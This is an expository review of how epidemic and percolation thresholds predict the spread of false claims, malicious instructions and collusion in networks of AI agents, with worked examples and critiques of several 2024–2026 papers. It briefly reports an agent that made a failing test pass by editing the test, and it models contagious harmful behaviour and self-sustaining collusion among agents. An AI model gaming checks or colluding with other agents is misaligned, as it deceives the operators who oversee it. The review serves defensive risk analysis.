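# How well simple spreading thresholds predict what happens on real networks of AI agents

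## What a spreading threshold is and what it assumes

A spreading threshold is the value of a parameter below which a model predicts that a newly introduced contagion dies out. The idea comes from epidemiology, where it separates diseases that fade after a few cases from diseases that can spread through a whole population. Researchers now apply it to networks of AI agents, meaning language models that read, write and use tools with little supervision. A contagion here is anything that passes from one agent to another by contact, such as a false claim, a malicious instruction or a file-naming convention.

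Agents form a network whenever one agent's output becomes another's input, whether through messages, shared files, forum posts or tool outputs. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how a common network or a writable service can link sessions that an operator gave separate tasks.

In most models, "below threshold" means only that a single introduction of a false claim would reach a vanishingly small share of an infinitely large population of interchangeable agents. If a vendor tells an operator that a population of 1,000 agents is below threshold, that doesn't cap how many of them the claim can reach. The result is also only as reliable as the model's description of how agents contact each other. The derivation is short and shows where both limits come from.

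### From a rate equation to R = 1

Most thresholds come from two models of disease in which infected nodes can recover. A recovered node can be infected again in the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible) but not in the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered). An agent that loses a false belief when its session ends, but may read the same claim tomorrow, fits SIS. An agent whose operator has permanently blocked a particular malicious instruction fits SIR. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) derives the threshold for both models in the same way.

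Take a well-mixed population, one in which every agent is equally likely to meet every other, and let $i$ be the infected share. An infected agent would pass the contagion on $\beta$ times per hour if everyone it met were susceptible. Only a share $1-i$ is susceptible, so new infections appear at the rate $\beta i(1-i)$. Infected agents recover at a rate $\mu$ per hour, which removes $\mu i$. In the SIS model the infected share therefore changes as

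$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta i(1-i) - \mu i.$$

Just after the introduction $i$ is close to zero and $1-i$ is close to one, which leaves $di/dt \approx (\beta-\mu)i$. The solution is exponential, $i(t) \approx i(0)e^{(\beta-\mu)t}$, and it grows if $\beta$ exceeds $\mu$ and shrinks if it does not. An infected agent stays infected for $1/\mu$ hours on average and infects $\beta$ others per hour, so the ratio

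$$R = \frac{\beta}{\mu}$$

is the expected number of new infections that one infected node causes when nearly all others are susceptible. This is the reproduction number (epidemiologists usually write $R_0$), and the threshold is $R = 1$.

Above the threshold the contagion grows until it runs short of susceptible agents. Setting $di/dt$ to zero with $i$ still positive gives $\beta(1-i) = \mu$, and so a steady infected share, the endemic level, of

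$$i^* = 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

The SIR model has the same early exponential growth and the same threshold, but no endemic level, because eventually too few susceptible hosts remain to sustain the contagion.

Suppose each agent that holds a false claim sends three messages an hour, and one recipient in ten believes the claim. Then $\beta = 0.3$. If reviewers correct an infected agent after five hours on average, $\mu = 0.2$ and $R = 1.5$. The infected share doubles about every seven hours at first and settles at one third. If reviewers work twice as fast, $\mu = 0.4$ and $R = 0.75$, and the infected share halves about every seven hours. This calculation does not use the size of the population.

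If contacts run along links and every agent has the same number of links, $\langle k \rangle$, the formula becomes $R = \langle k \rangle \beta/\mu$, where $\beta$ is now the rate per link. *Phase Boundary of a Stochastic Watts-Threshold SIS Model on Random Networks* (2026) gives an equivalent form, which multiplies the transmission probability per contact by the mean duration of infection and the mean number of links.

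### The percolation route

A second way to derive a threshold for the SIR model uses the actual network. Since a recovered agent cannot catch the contagion again, the contagion can cross each link at most once. We can therefore ignore timing and decide in advance whether it would cross each link. In *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, Newman calls the average probability of crossing the transmissibility, $T$. If we keep each link with probability $T$ and delete the others, the outbreak eventually reaches all the agents still connected to the first infected agent, and no others.

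Physicists call this bond percolation. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (Porter and Gleeson, 2014) also describes site percolation, which removes nodes instead of links. In both, the percolation threshold is the share of surviving links or nodes at which a giant component, a connected cluster of system-wide size, first appears. A giant component among the surviving links makes a large SIR outbreak possible.

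The simplest case is the random graph, in which any two nodes have a link with the same probability. Follow a link to an agent there, and that agent has on average $\langle k \rangle$ further links, each of which the contagion crosses with probability $T$. The chain keeps going if $T\langle k \rangle$ exceeds one, so the threshold is

$$T_c = \frac{1}{\langle k \rangle}.$$

If agents have five links on average, $T_c$ is 0.2. When $T$ is 0.1, half the threshold, Newman's formula gives an average outbreak of two agents, including the first.

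Percolation and the mean-field formula can give different thresholds even on a network with no hubs. Suppose every agent has exactly four links, arranged at random, and infected agents recover at a constant rate. The mean-field threshold is $\beta/\mu = 1/4$. The percolation threshold is $T_c = 1/3$, because an agent has only three neighbours besides the one that infected it. With constant rates, $T = \beta/(\beta+\mu)$, so the percolation threshold corresponds to $\beta/\mu = 1/2$. An operator using the mean-field formula would therefore calculate $R = 2$ for a contagion that is just at its threshold. This error overstates the risk of spread, but other errors understate it.

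Newman presented the match between SIR outbreaks and bond percolation as exact. Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, showed that it is not exact when the duration of infection varies. A node that stays infected for longer is more likely to infect all of its neighbours, while bond percolation treats those transmissions as independent. For Newman's model, percolation still gives the correct threshold, average outbreak size below it and final epidemic size above it, but not the correct probability of an epidemic. Hiraoka and Saramäki (2026), in *Disentangling epidemics and percolation*, set out the general conditions for the match. Transmissions must be independent of one another and equally probable on every link, and therefore in both directions. On large random networks, percolation still gives the correct expected epidemic size if transmissions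 from the same node are correlated. On networks with short loops, it gives the correct chance of infection for even a single node only when all the conditions hold.

### The assumptions, and the network features they leave out

The well-mixed calculation assumes the following:

- every agent has the same number of links;
- contacts are random;
- an agent's neighbours have no special tendency to be neighbours of each other;
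- links are fixed;
- the probability of transmission is constant;
- each exposure acts independently of the others;
- the population is very large.

Newman, writing about disease, judged that the assumptions of full mixing, equal numbers of contacts and uniform transmission never hold in real life and are badly wrong in at least some cases. Each assumption leaves out a named feature of real networks.

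A node's degree is its number of links. Where links have a direction, in-degree and out-degree are counted separately, so an agent that reads two feeds and writes to forty others has in-degree 2 and out-degree 40. In a heavy-tailed network, a few nodes, called hubs, have far more links than the average, as when most agents exchange messages with three others and one coordinator exchanges messages with 600. Newman simulated SIR outbreaks on networks of 100,000 nodes with a skewed spread of degrees. In one case his theory gave a threshold of $T_c = 0.329$, which matched his simulations, whereas a fully mixed model with the same average number of transmissions gave 0.558. For any contagion between those two values, the fully mixed model would wrongly predict no large outbreak.

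The assumption of random contacts comes from the mean-field approximation, which replaces each node's actual neighbours with an average and ignores correlations between neighbours' states. A threshold can account for some of the network's structure by using the spectral radius, $\rho(A)$, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix $A$ that lists the network's links. If every agent has $k$ links, $\rho(A) = k$. For a hub with 100 neighbours that have no other links, $\rho(A) = 10$, although the mean degree is only about 2. *On the Dynamics of Deterministic Epidemic Propagation over Networks* (2017) reviews earlier SIS models whose threshold depends on the spectral radius. In the simplest version, the contagion dies out if $\rho(A)\beta/\mu$ is below one. This threshold uses the network's actual links but still ignores correlations between neighbours' states.

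Clustering is the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other. An agent's four neighbours form six possible pairs, so if three of those pairs are linked, the agent's local clustering is 0.5. In a random graph of 1,000 agents with an average of five links each, local clustering is about 0.005. Teams of agents that review each other's work will have clustering much closer to 0.5 than to 0.005.

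The assumption that links are fixed fails in temporal and adaptive networks. In a temporal network, links are active only at certain times. If A and B exchange messages at nine o'clock and B and C at ten, a claim that starts with A can reach C that morning, but a claim that starts with C cannot reach A, even though a static map shows the same path in both directions. In an adaptive network, links change in response to the state of the nodes. Porter and Gleeson's example is a child with flu who stays home from school, which changes who meets whom. An agent that stops reading a forum after it spots a planted instruction also changes its links.

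A constant transmission probability is a doubtful assumption for agents that learn or repair things as they work. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) uses a single fixed probability that a fault crosses from one component to the next, and describes this as a simplification. In one episode it reports, an agent repaired a failing test by making it match the code, which changed one of the factors behind that probability. A value fitted in one context may not hold after the agents adapt.

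Independent exposure means that each contact has its own chance of transmitting, regardless of earlier contacts. Flu roughly works that way. In a complex contagion, a node usually adopts only after exposure from several neighbours. A common version of the rule has a node adopt once the share of its neighbours that have adopted exceeds some level. At a level of 0.4, a node with four neighbours adopts once two of them have. Beliefs among AI agents may well spread this way, since *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that they spread further on clustered networks than on random ones, a mark of complex contagion. For conventions, the threshold is often expressed as a critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that can overturn an established convention. If 20 committed agents in a population of 100 fail to change the date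 format that the others use, and 25 succeed, the critical mass lies between 20 and 25 per cent.

Porter and Gleeson report that mean-field theories often predict overall behaviour reasonably well even on networks that violate their assumptions, provided the network is well connected and the system is far from any bifurcation point, a value at which behaviour changes in kind. A spreading threshold is such a point, so the approximation is least reliable where safety claims depend on it most. In one example, they used random networks of 100,000 nodes with four links each, where a node needed two active neighbours to adopt. The mean-field equation predicted that the contagion would take over the whole network, but in simulations it reached a very small fraction of the nodes.

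The threshold also assumes a very large population. In a small one, transmissions soon go to nodes that are already infected. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* works through sample outbreaks among 50 people, with reproduction numbers of 1.5 and 2.5, that stop only for this reason. Chance also matters more in a small population. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* notes that in any finite SIS population, random fluctuations eventually end the contagion, even well above the threshold. The useful question is therefore how long that takes and how many agents the contagion reaches first.

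### Four different predictions

A threshold shows only whether an outbreak can start, although people also use it to predict how probable an outbreak is, how large it will get and how fast it will grow. $R > 1$ is necessary for an outbreak in both deterministic and stochastic models, but it is sufficient only in deterministic ones.

The probability of a large outbreak depends on more than $R$. Allen, Boudreau and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the diversity of early epidemic spread on networks*, point out that forecasters often treat an outbreak as certain once $R$ exceeds one. For a standard model with constant rates, Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, give the chance that an outbreak starting with $n$ cases dies out early as $1/R^n$. With $R = 1.5$, one infected agent sets off a large outbreak a third of the time, and five do so 87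 per cent of the time. But if all infections last equally long, one infected agent sets off a large outbreak 58 per cent of the time at the same $R$, which is the discrepancy that Kenah and Robins identified.

The threshold alone does not give the size of an outbreak. In the simulations of *Contact-Based Model for Epidemic Spreading on Temporal Networks*, outbreak sizes form one hump below the threshold and two above it, one for early extinctions and one for global spread, so above the threshold an average over all runs describes neither outcome. For a well-mixed SIR population, the share $r$ that a large outbreak eventually reaches solves $r = 1 - e^{-Rr}$, which gives 58 per cent at $R = 1.5$. The SIS endemic level at the same $R$ is 33 per cent. The SIR formula fails when some nodes infect many others and most infect none. In *Beyond R_0*, Hébert-Dufresne, Althouse and colleagues (2020)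 compare the 1918 influenza with the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which infected about a tenth of one per cent as many people even though both diseases had reproduction numbers between one and two. Better health care and changed behaviour explain part of the gap, and the researchers attribute another part to uneven transmission, since most Ebola patients infected nobody and a few infected more than ten. The well-mixed formula consistently overestimated outbreak size across the six diseases they examined.

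An outbreak's speed depends on $\beta - \mu$, so it can change while $R$, which depends on $\beta/\mu$, stays the same. If the agents in the earlier example exchanged and corrected claims sixty times as fast, $R$ would still be 1.5, but the infected share would double in seven minutes instead of seven hours. Percolation cannot give the speed either, because it describes only an outbreak's final outcome, as *The structure and function of complex networks* explains.

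### Large outbreaks below the threshold

A subcritical contagion, one with $R$ below one, always dies out in these models, but it may infect many agents first. Arinaminpathy and McLean give the mean outbreak size, counting the first case, as $1/(1-R)$, which is 1.1 at $R = 0.1$, 10 at $R = 0.9$ and 100 at $R = 0.99$. If the number of agents that each infected agent infects follows a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of outbreak size at $R = 0.9$ is 30, three times the mean. Uneven transmission makes outbreak sizes vary even more. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R_0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, studied monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s, where the estimated $R$ was 0.30. They found that models which allow for uneven transmission predict more isolated cases and more large chains.

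According to *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007), the largest SIR outbreak exactly at the threshold grows as $N^{2/3}$ in a network of $N$ nodes without big hubs. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100 agents out of 1,000, or 10,000 out of a million. The share falls from a tenth to a hundredth as the population grows, which is consistent with the theorem about vanishing shares, but an outbreak that reaches a tenth of the agents still matters to someone running 1,000 of them.

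Early spread also depends on where the contagion starts. In the example above of a hub with 100 neighbours, a contagion with $\beta/\mu = 0.08$ is below the spectral threshold, since $10 \times 0.08 = 0.8$, which is less than 1. If it starts at the hub, it still infects about seven neighbours before the hub recovers. *The epidemicity index of recurrent SARS-CoV-2 infections* gives conditions for this kind of temporary growth when the reproduction number is below one.

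Repeated introductions also add up. If 20 agents a day pick up a false claim from outside and $R$ is 0.9, there will be about 200 infections a day for as long as the introductions continue. Repeated introductions also make it hard to tell from live data whether $R$ is below the threshold. *Critical fluctuations in epidemic models explain COVID-19 post-lockdown dynamics* simulates an SIR population with a steady trickle of imported cases and a true reproduction ratio of 0.9, and the measured ratio stays around one.

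A long record of tiny outbreaks also doesn't prove that a contagion will stay subcritical. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated a pathogen that needed several mutations before it could spread well between people, where the intermediate mutations barely helped it spread. In one run it entered the population 6,173 times before it took off, and only 0.16 per cent of the outbreaks exceeded two cases. A malicious instruction that agents reword as they pass it on could plausibly change in the same way.

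## Thresholds proposed for networks of AI agents

Researchers have proposed thresholds for several kinds of contagion among AI agents, including the spread of false claims, harmful behaviour and a preference for one style of reasoning. Some researchers advise operators to check the threshold before deploying a system. Their models differ mainly in which agents can contact each other and in how adding links affects the number of messages.

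### Random meetings

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early threshold for the spread of a harmful behaviour that one agent can pass to another in conversation. In each round, $N$ agents form random pairs of one questioner and one answerer. An agent that carries the behaviour passes it to its partner with probability $\beta$ when it is the questioner, and never when it is the answerer. Each carrier recovers with probability $\gamma$ per round.

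If a share $c$ of the agents are carriers, the chance that a given pair has an infected questioner and a susceptible answerer is $c(1-c)$. There are $N/2$ pairs, so

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c.$$

This is the SIS equation with the infection rate halved, because an agent asks the questions in only half of the rounds. The reproduction number is $R = \beta/(2\gamma)$, and above the threshold the infected share settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, $R$ is 4 and three quarters of the agents end up as carriers. Gu and colleagues conclude that a defence provably works if it ensures $\beta \le 2\gamma$, by making transmission less likely or recovery more likely. In the example, the recovery probability would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.4. They leave open how to build such a defence.

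The guarantee applies only to the long run. When $\beta$ is exactly $2\gamma$, the infected share falls slowly. With $\beta = 0.8$ and half of the agents infected at the start, about 2 per cent are still infected after 100 rounds. The equation also leaves out chance. In the example with $R = 4$, a contagion that starts with one agent dies out about one time in six.

Random pairing makes spread fast because carriers keep meeting new agents. The number of rounds needed to infect a given share grows only with the logarithm of $N$. If every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. Gu and colleagues report that their equation fits their simulations, but the simulated agents also met in random pairs, so the fit supports the derivation without testing the assumption of random pairing.

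Work on conventions has mostly let every agent interact with every other, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports the same of earlier studies of coordination among AI agents. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the critical mass approaches the mean-field value as the population grows.

Assuming an unrealistic contact pattern matters less when a system is far from the threshold of $R = 1$. If the formula gives $R = 4$ and the true value is half that, the contagion can still spread. With the same error, a system for which the formula gives $R = 1.5$ has a true value of 0.75, so the contagion dies out even though the formula predicts that it can spread.

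### Thresholds in population size and density

In *Critical Mass*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Jenkins derives critical values of population size, network density and communication bandwidth beyond which collusion among agents sustains itself. Jenkins compares the onset of self-sustaining collusion to percolation on random graphs.

In the standard random graph, any two agents are linked with probability $p$. Each of $N$ agents then has about $Np$ links, and a giant component appears at $Np = 1$. With $p$ fixed at 1 per cent, that happens at about 100 agents. An operator could therefore cross the threshold by adding agents, without changing how any of them behaves.

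This conclusion depends on density staying constant as the system grows. If new agents arrive in teams of five that mostly talk among themselves, each agent has about four links however many teams there are, so density falls as teams are added. An operator would then do better to monitor the links between teams than to limit the number of agents.

Jenkins also defines a reproduction number for compromised behaviour that spreads through trust networks, and derives conditions under which one compromised agent causes the whole system to fail. In the abstract, Jenkins offers "actionable deployment guidelines" and reports simulations across network topologies, agent architectures and adversarial scenarios, but does not name the topologies or state the conditions. An operator would need both to tell whether a guideline applies to a given system.

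### A threshold for a particular network

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) gives a formula that uses the network's actual links. The contagion is a single false claim that someone outside the system can check. An agent is susceptible until it receives the claim, exposed once it has, infectious while it repeats the claim as true, and corrected while it rejects the claim and still has the correction available. A corrected agent that loses the correction, for instance when its memory is cleared, becomes susceptible again. An observer can assign these states from the messages agents send, without guessing what the agents believe.

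If agents are equally susceptible and every link carries the same exposure,

$$R = q\tau\rho(A).$$

Here $\tau$ is the expected exposure that an infectious agent delivers along one link before someone corrects that agent, and $q$ is the chance that an exposure produces a new spreader. The spectral radius $\rho(A)$ acts as an effective number of links per agent.

The chance $q$ has two parts:

$$q = s\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma+\nu},$$

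where $s$ is the share of agents that have no correction when the claim arrives, $\sigma$ is the rate at which exposed agents adopt the claim and $\nu$ is the rate at which they reject it. If half of the agents have already checked the claim and the rest adopt it one time in three, $q$ is one sixth. Checking claims in advance lowers $s$, screening incoming messages raises $\nu$, and correcting spreaders sooner lowers $\tau$. Halving $s$ or $\tau$ halves $R$.

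The general version of the theorem lets each agent have its own rates, but it is still a mean-field approximation. Niu and colleagues describe the threshold as exact for their deterministic equations. In a finite network, though, the probability of a large cascade changes smoothly as $R$ passes one.

Cutting links lowers this $R$ or leaves it unchanged, but agents also need links to catch each other's mistakes. Niu and colleagues model this benefit as a majority vote. Each agent is right with probability $p$, hears one answer from each of its $d$ neighbours, and follows the majority of the $d+1$ answers, which are assumed to be independent. Accuracy rises with $d$, except that an extra vote that makes the total even doesn't help, because it only creates ties. A target accuracy therefore sets a minimum number of links per agent.

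In their worked case there are 32 agents, each right 65 per cent of the time, and the target is 90 per cent. Each agent then needs at least 16 neighbours. In an undirected network, $\rho(A)$ cannot be smaller than the lowest number of links any agent has, so every network that meets the target has $R \ge 16q\tau$. With $\tau = 0.12$, the outcome depends on how easily agents adopt the claim:

| Chance that an exposure produces a spreader, $q$ | Networks that are both accurate and below threshold |
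|---|---|
| 1/6 | Every network with at least 16 links per agent, since $R$ is only 0.62 even if all 32 agents are linked to each other |
| 1/3 | Those with $\rho(A)$ below 25; if all agents have equally many links, 16 to 24 links each |
| 2/3 | None, since $R$ is at least 1.28 |

This is a stronger safety claim than a threshold alone, because in the last case rearranging the links cannot help. Operators would have to make agents harder to convince, correct them faster, or accept less accurate votes.

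The minimum of 16 links depends heavily on the agents answering independently. If they all run the same model and share a misconception, they repeat it in their votes, and accuracy may never reach 90 per cent. The calculation also makes two incompatible assumptions about the agents. In the vote, an agent with 16 neighbours goes wrong only if at least nine of the 17 answers are wrong, but in the contagion model a single exposure can be enough. Agents that followed majorities would spread false claims by complex contagion, which $R = q\tau\rho(A)$ does not describe. Niu and colleagues call the vote an analytic benchmark and keep it separate from their evidence on spread. The range of 16 to 24 links therefore comes from combining two models, and nobody has measured it in a working system.

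### Message budgets per link and per sender

The calculation above fixes the exposure on each link, so an agent with 30 links delivers twice as much exposure as one with 15. Niu and colleagues also analyse senders that have a fixed total budget $b$ of exposure and divide it equally among their recipients. An agent with 15 recipients then delivers $b/15$ to each, and an agent with 30 delivers $b/30$. Either way it delivers $b$ in total, and

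$$R = qb.$$

The formula no longer depends on density or any other feature of the network. The result holds for any directed network in which each agent has at least one recipient and all are equally susceptible, including networks with large hubs. For example, if $q$ is 0.1 and exposure is 0.12 per link, a coordinator with 600 recipients infects about seven other agents on average, while an ordinary agent with three recipients infects 0.04. If each sender instead has an exposure budget of 1.8, both infect 0.18 on average.

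The software determines which case fits better. A forum post or a shared file reaches every reader without extra work by the agent that wrote it, which resembles a fixed exposure per link. An agent that writes a separate message to each recipient and has a limited number of tokens resembles a sender with a fixed budget. Many systems will contain both. Niu and colleagues point out that models of disease already make this distinction. However, a map of an agent network is not enough to choose between the two formulas.

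The same result explains why the simple *Agent Smith* formula might still hold on a more realistic network. Each agent in that model has one conversation per round, however many others it could meet. A carrier stays infected for $1/\gamma$ rounds on average and asks the questions in half of them, so it makes $1/(2\gamma)$ exposures. Each exposure succeeds with probability $\beta$, which again gives $R = \beta/(2\gamma)$. Within the mean-field approximation, confining agents to fixed neighbours would not change this threshold if each agent still started the same number of conversations. It could still change how many agents the contagion reaches and how quickly.

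### Simulations at the same reproduction number

Niu and colleagues checked their predictions with 21,000 simulated runs on networks of 32 agents. They arranged the agents in a ring, linked each to others in the same pattern, and varied the number of links per agent from 8 to 30. They tried three values of $q$ and both kinds of message budget, with 500 runs for each combination. A run counted as an outbreak if at least seven agents became infectious.

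With a fixed exposure per link and $q = 1/3$, agents with 16 links had $R = 0.64$ and an outbreak probability of 0.046. Agents with 30 links had $R = 1.20$ and an outbreak probability of 0.196. The threshold lies between these two values of $R$, and outbreaks were more likely above it, as predicted. But about four in five runs above the threshold produced no outbreak, and an operator who regards seven misinformed agents out of 32 as a serious failure would still face a risk of nearly 5 per cent per introduction below it.

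With a fixed budget per sender, changing the number of links left $R$ the same but changed the outbreak probability. At $R = 1.20$, the probability ranged from 0.158 to 0.282. That spread of 0.124 is nearly as large as the rise of 0.150 that came with crossing the threshold in the other setting. Topology can therefore nearly double the probability of an outbreak even where it has no effect on the threshold.

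These runs test a small part of the theory. The simulated agents were programmed to follow the model's transition rules, so the runs show how much a deterministic threshold misses in a small population, but not whether language models follow those rules. Every agent also had the same number of links, so the runs don't cover networks with hubs, where $\rho(A)$ differs from the average degree.

### A test with six language-model agents

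Niu and colleagues then ran an experiment with six copies of xAI's language model grok-4.3. They linked the agents in three different networks, giving each agent two neighbours (a ring), four, or five (a complete network). The agents answered 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. In each trial, the researchers planted a false answer with one agent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it.

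Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90, and saw the false report labelled with a reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the answer with the higher stated reliability, or answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. Two of the six private reliabilities were below 0.80, so one in three exposed neighbours adopted the false answer.

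| Neighbours per agent | Mean number of neighbours that adopted the false answer | Mean share of the other five agents eventually reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 |

The middle column is one third of the number of neighbours, as the design implies. This confirms that agents under a fixed exposure per link infect more neighbours when they have more of them. It gives little evidence of how readily language models believe false claims in ordinary work, and Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of controlled instruction-following.

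The last column is more informative about thresholds. It covers 12 of the questions, for which the researchers let the cascade run to its end. On the complete network, the first agent infected 1.667 others on average, which would suggest sustained growth in a large population. But the cascade always stopped after that first generation. The planted answer had already reached every agent, and only those with weak private sources could adopt it, so no one was left to infect. With six agents, an average above one in the first generation does not predict a second generation.

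The results are also hard to generalise because the experiment used one model, invented questions and one family of networks, and each agent decided only once. Adding links changed path lengths and clustering as well as degree, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of degree.

### Thresholds estimated from agents' outputs

Some models are based on the behaviour of language-model agents themselves. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model how small errors become a shared false conclusion when agents collaborate. Two other papers give explicit tests based on the spectral radius, but in both there is a problem with what the spectral radius measures.

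Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, studies how a preference for a reasoning strategy, such as working step by step or citing evidence, spreads among three agents that judge each other's answers. Liu lets one agent judge another for 20 rounds and measures how far the second agent's mix of strategies moves. These measurements fill a matrix $\Gamma$, with ones on the diagonal to represent each agent's influence on itself. Liu expects a cascade in a fully connected group if the spectral radius $\rho(\Gamma)$ exceeds one.

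With this definition, a fully connected group can hardly fail to exceed one. If each of three agents influences each other agent by an amount $g$, then

$$\rho(\Gamma) = 1 + 2g,$$

and any positive influence puts the group above the threshold. Liu acknowledges that the criterion is "nearly tautological" for such groups. Three copies of a DeepSeek model had $\rho(\Gamma) = 1.391$. Removing the ones from the diagonal leaves 0.391, which is well below one and reverses the verdict, although Liu maintains that the classification survives the change.

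The matrix also counts random drift as contagion, because it measures how far an agent's strategies moved but not whether they moved towards the judge's preference. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, $\rho(\Gamma)$ was still about 1.19. In one comparison, agents moved slightly further with coin flips (0.169) than with real judges (0.149).

The matrix also adds up the influence of separate judges, whereas Liu's results suggest that their influences partly cancel. Replacing one judge with a voting committee of three reduced the effective influence by 69 per cent on average. In a direct test of the fully connected group, consisting of a single run, the measure of variety in agents' strategies fell as predicted, but by less than 2 per cent. Liu still advises operators to confirm before deployment that $\rho(\Gamma)$ is comfortably below 1.0, a check that no fully connected group with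 any measurable influence between its members could pass.

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models false claims that agents generate themselves and then repeat to each other. If $H_t$ lists each agent's rate of false claims in round $t$, then

$$H_{t+1} = P H_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $P$ contains the influence of each agent on each other agent and $\varepsilon_t$ represents random disturbances and newly generated errors. With $\rho(P)$ below one, Jamshidi concludes that false claims fade over successive rounds. The paper also defines a simpler reproduction number, the average over agents of the total influence each receives, and interprets values below one in the same way.

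Most of the experiments used six agents built from three different language models, which answered 1,317 questions over five rounds of discussion. Under attack and without a defence, the results were:

| Network | Reproduction number | Final error level divided by initial level |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| Fully connected | 1.13 | 1.37 |
| "Scale-free" (with hubs) | 1.21 | 1.45 |

The ranking is plausible, but false claims on the ring grew by 18 per cent even though the reproduction number was below one. The equation allows this because agents add new errors in each round, and these accumulate. If all agents are alike and the influence is 0.86, the error level rises towards about seven times the amount added per round. A reproduction number below one therefore limits the build-up but does not make errors fade. Jamshidi's proposed defence lowered the average reproduction number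 from 1.08 to 0.81, but errors still grew by 8 per cent.

Averaging over agents also causes a problem on networks with hubs. In the earlier example of a hub with 100 neighbours, an influence of 0.3 in each direction along every link gives an average of about 0.6, which looks safe even though $\rho(P)$ is 3. A network of six agents is too small to have such a large gap, because no agent can have more than five neighbours.

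The estimates also change with the length of the discussion. In the undefended system of six agents, the reproduction number was 0.96 after three rounds, 1.08 after five and 1.32 after ten, so the same system would be below the threshold of 1 after three rounds and above it after five. Jamshidi also lists a value of 0.34 for a single agent, although a single agent has no others to infect. These numbers may still be useful for comparing defences within one experiment, but they are not a fixed property of a network that an operator could measure once and rely on.

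### What each model assumes

The table below compares the assumptions behind the formulas. A dash marks an assumption that the abstract of *Critical Mass* does not specify.

| Model | Contacts | Differences between agents | Changes in links | Exposure when an agent gains links | Repeated exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Random pairs | None | New random pairs each round | Fixed per sender | Independent |
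| Jenkins | Random graph, by analogy | Varied in simulations | – | – | – |
| Niu and colleagues, fixed exposure per link | Any fixed network | None in the simple formula; allowed in the general one | None | Grows with the number of links | Independent |
| Niu and colleagues, fixed budget per sender | Any fixed network in which every agent has a recipient | Number of links only | None | Stays the same in total | Independent |
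| Liu | Fully connected group | Separate influence for each pair | None | Grows with the number of links | Effects add up |
| Jamshidi | Ring, fully connected or hub network | Separate influence for each pair | None in the experiments | Estimated for each network | Effects add up |

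## Theory: networks with a few very connected nodes

A hub has many neighbours that can infect it, so a contagion tends to reach it early, and once infected, the hub can pass the contagion to many others. These two effects multiply, so thresholds on uneven networks depend on the squares of the nodes' degrees.

Suppose a network has 1,000 agents, of which 980 have 4 links each and 20 are hubs with 100 links each. The mean degree is 5.92. Counting both ends of every link gives 5,920 ends, of which 2,000 are at hubs. A contagion that follows a random link therefore reaches a hub 34 per cent of the time, although hubs are only 2 per cent of the agents. The agent it reaches has 36.4 links on average, about six times the mean degree.

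### The degree-based threshold

In 2001, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, built this effect into the SIS model by grouping nodes by degree. Let $P(k)$ be the share of nodes that have $k$ links, and $i_k$ the infected share of those nodes. If $\Theta$ is the chance that a random link leads to an infected node, then

$$\frac{di_k}{dt} = \beta k(1-i_k)\Theta - \mu i_k, \qquad \Theta = \frac{\sum_k kP(k)\,i_k}{\langle k\rangle}.$$

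The factor $k$ in the first equation means that well-connected nodes catch the contagion more often. The factor $k$ in the second means that they account for more of the links along which it spreads. Just after an introduction $1-i_k$ is close to one. Multiplying the first equation by $kP(k)/\langle k\rangle$ and adding up over all degrees then gives

$$\frac{d\Theta}{dt} \approx \left(\beta\frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{\langle k\rangle} - \mu\right)\Theta,$$

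where $\langle k^2\rangle$ is the mean squared degree. The contagion grows if $\beta/\mu$ exceeds

$$\frac{\langle k\rangle}{\langle k^2\rangle},$$

and the reproduction number is $R = (\beta/\mu)\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle$. If all nodes have the same degree, this is the earlier formula $R = \langle k\rangle\beta/\mu$.

In the example, $\langle k^2\rangle$ is 215.68. With $\beta/\mu = 0.1$, the well-mixed formula gives $R = 0.59$ and the degree-based formula gives $R = 3.64$. An operator who knew only the average number of links would conclude that a false claim dies out, but according to the degree-based formula it spreads.

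The infection doesn't spread to most agents, though. Solving the same equations for the steady state gives an infected share of 77 per cent among the hubs, 12 per cent among the other agents and 13 per cent overall. The well-mixed formula for the endemic level, $1-1/R$, would give 73 per cent at $R = 3.64$. Hubs lower the threshold far more than they raise the number of agents infected, because most agents still have only four links.

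The degree-based formula treats all nodes of the same degree as interchangeable. Porter and Gleeson point out that this may fail if the nodes belong to different communities. The formula also assumes that a hub makes more attempts at transmission because it has more links. If each sender instead divides a fixed budget of exposure among its recipients, as in the second case that Niu and colleagues analysed, a hub's extra links don't increase its total attempts.

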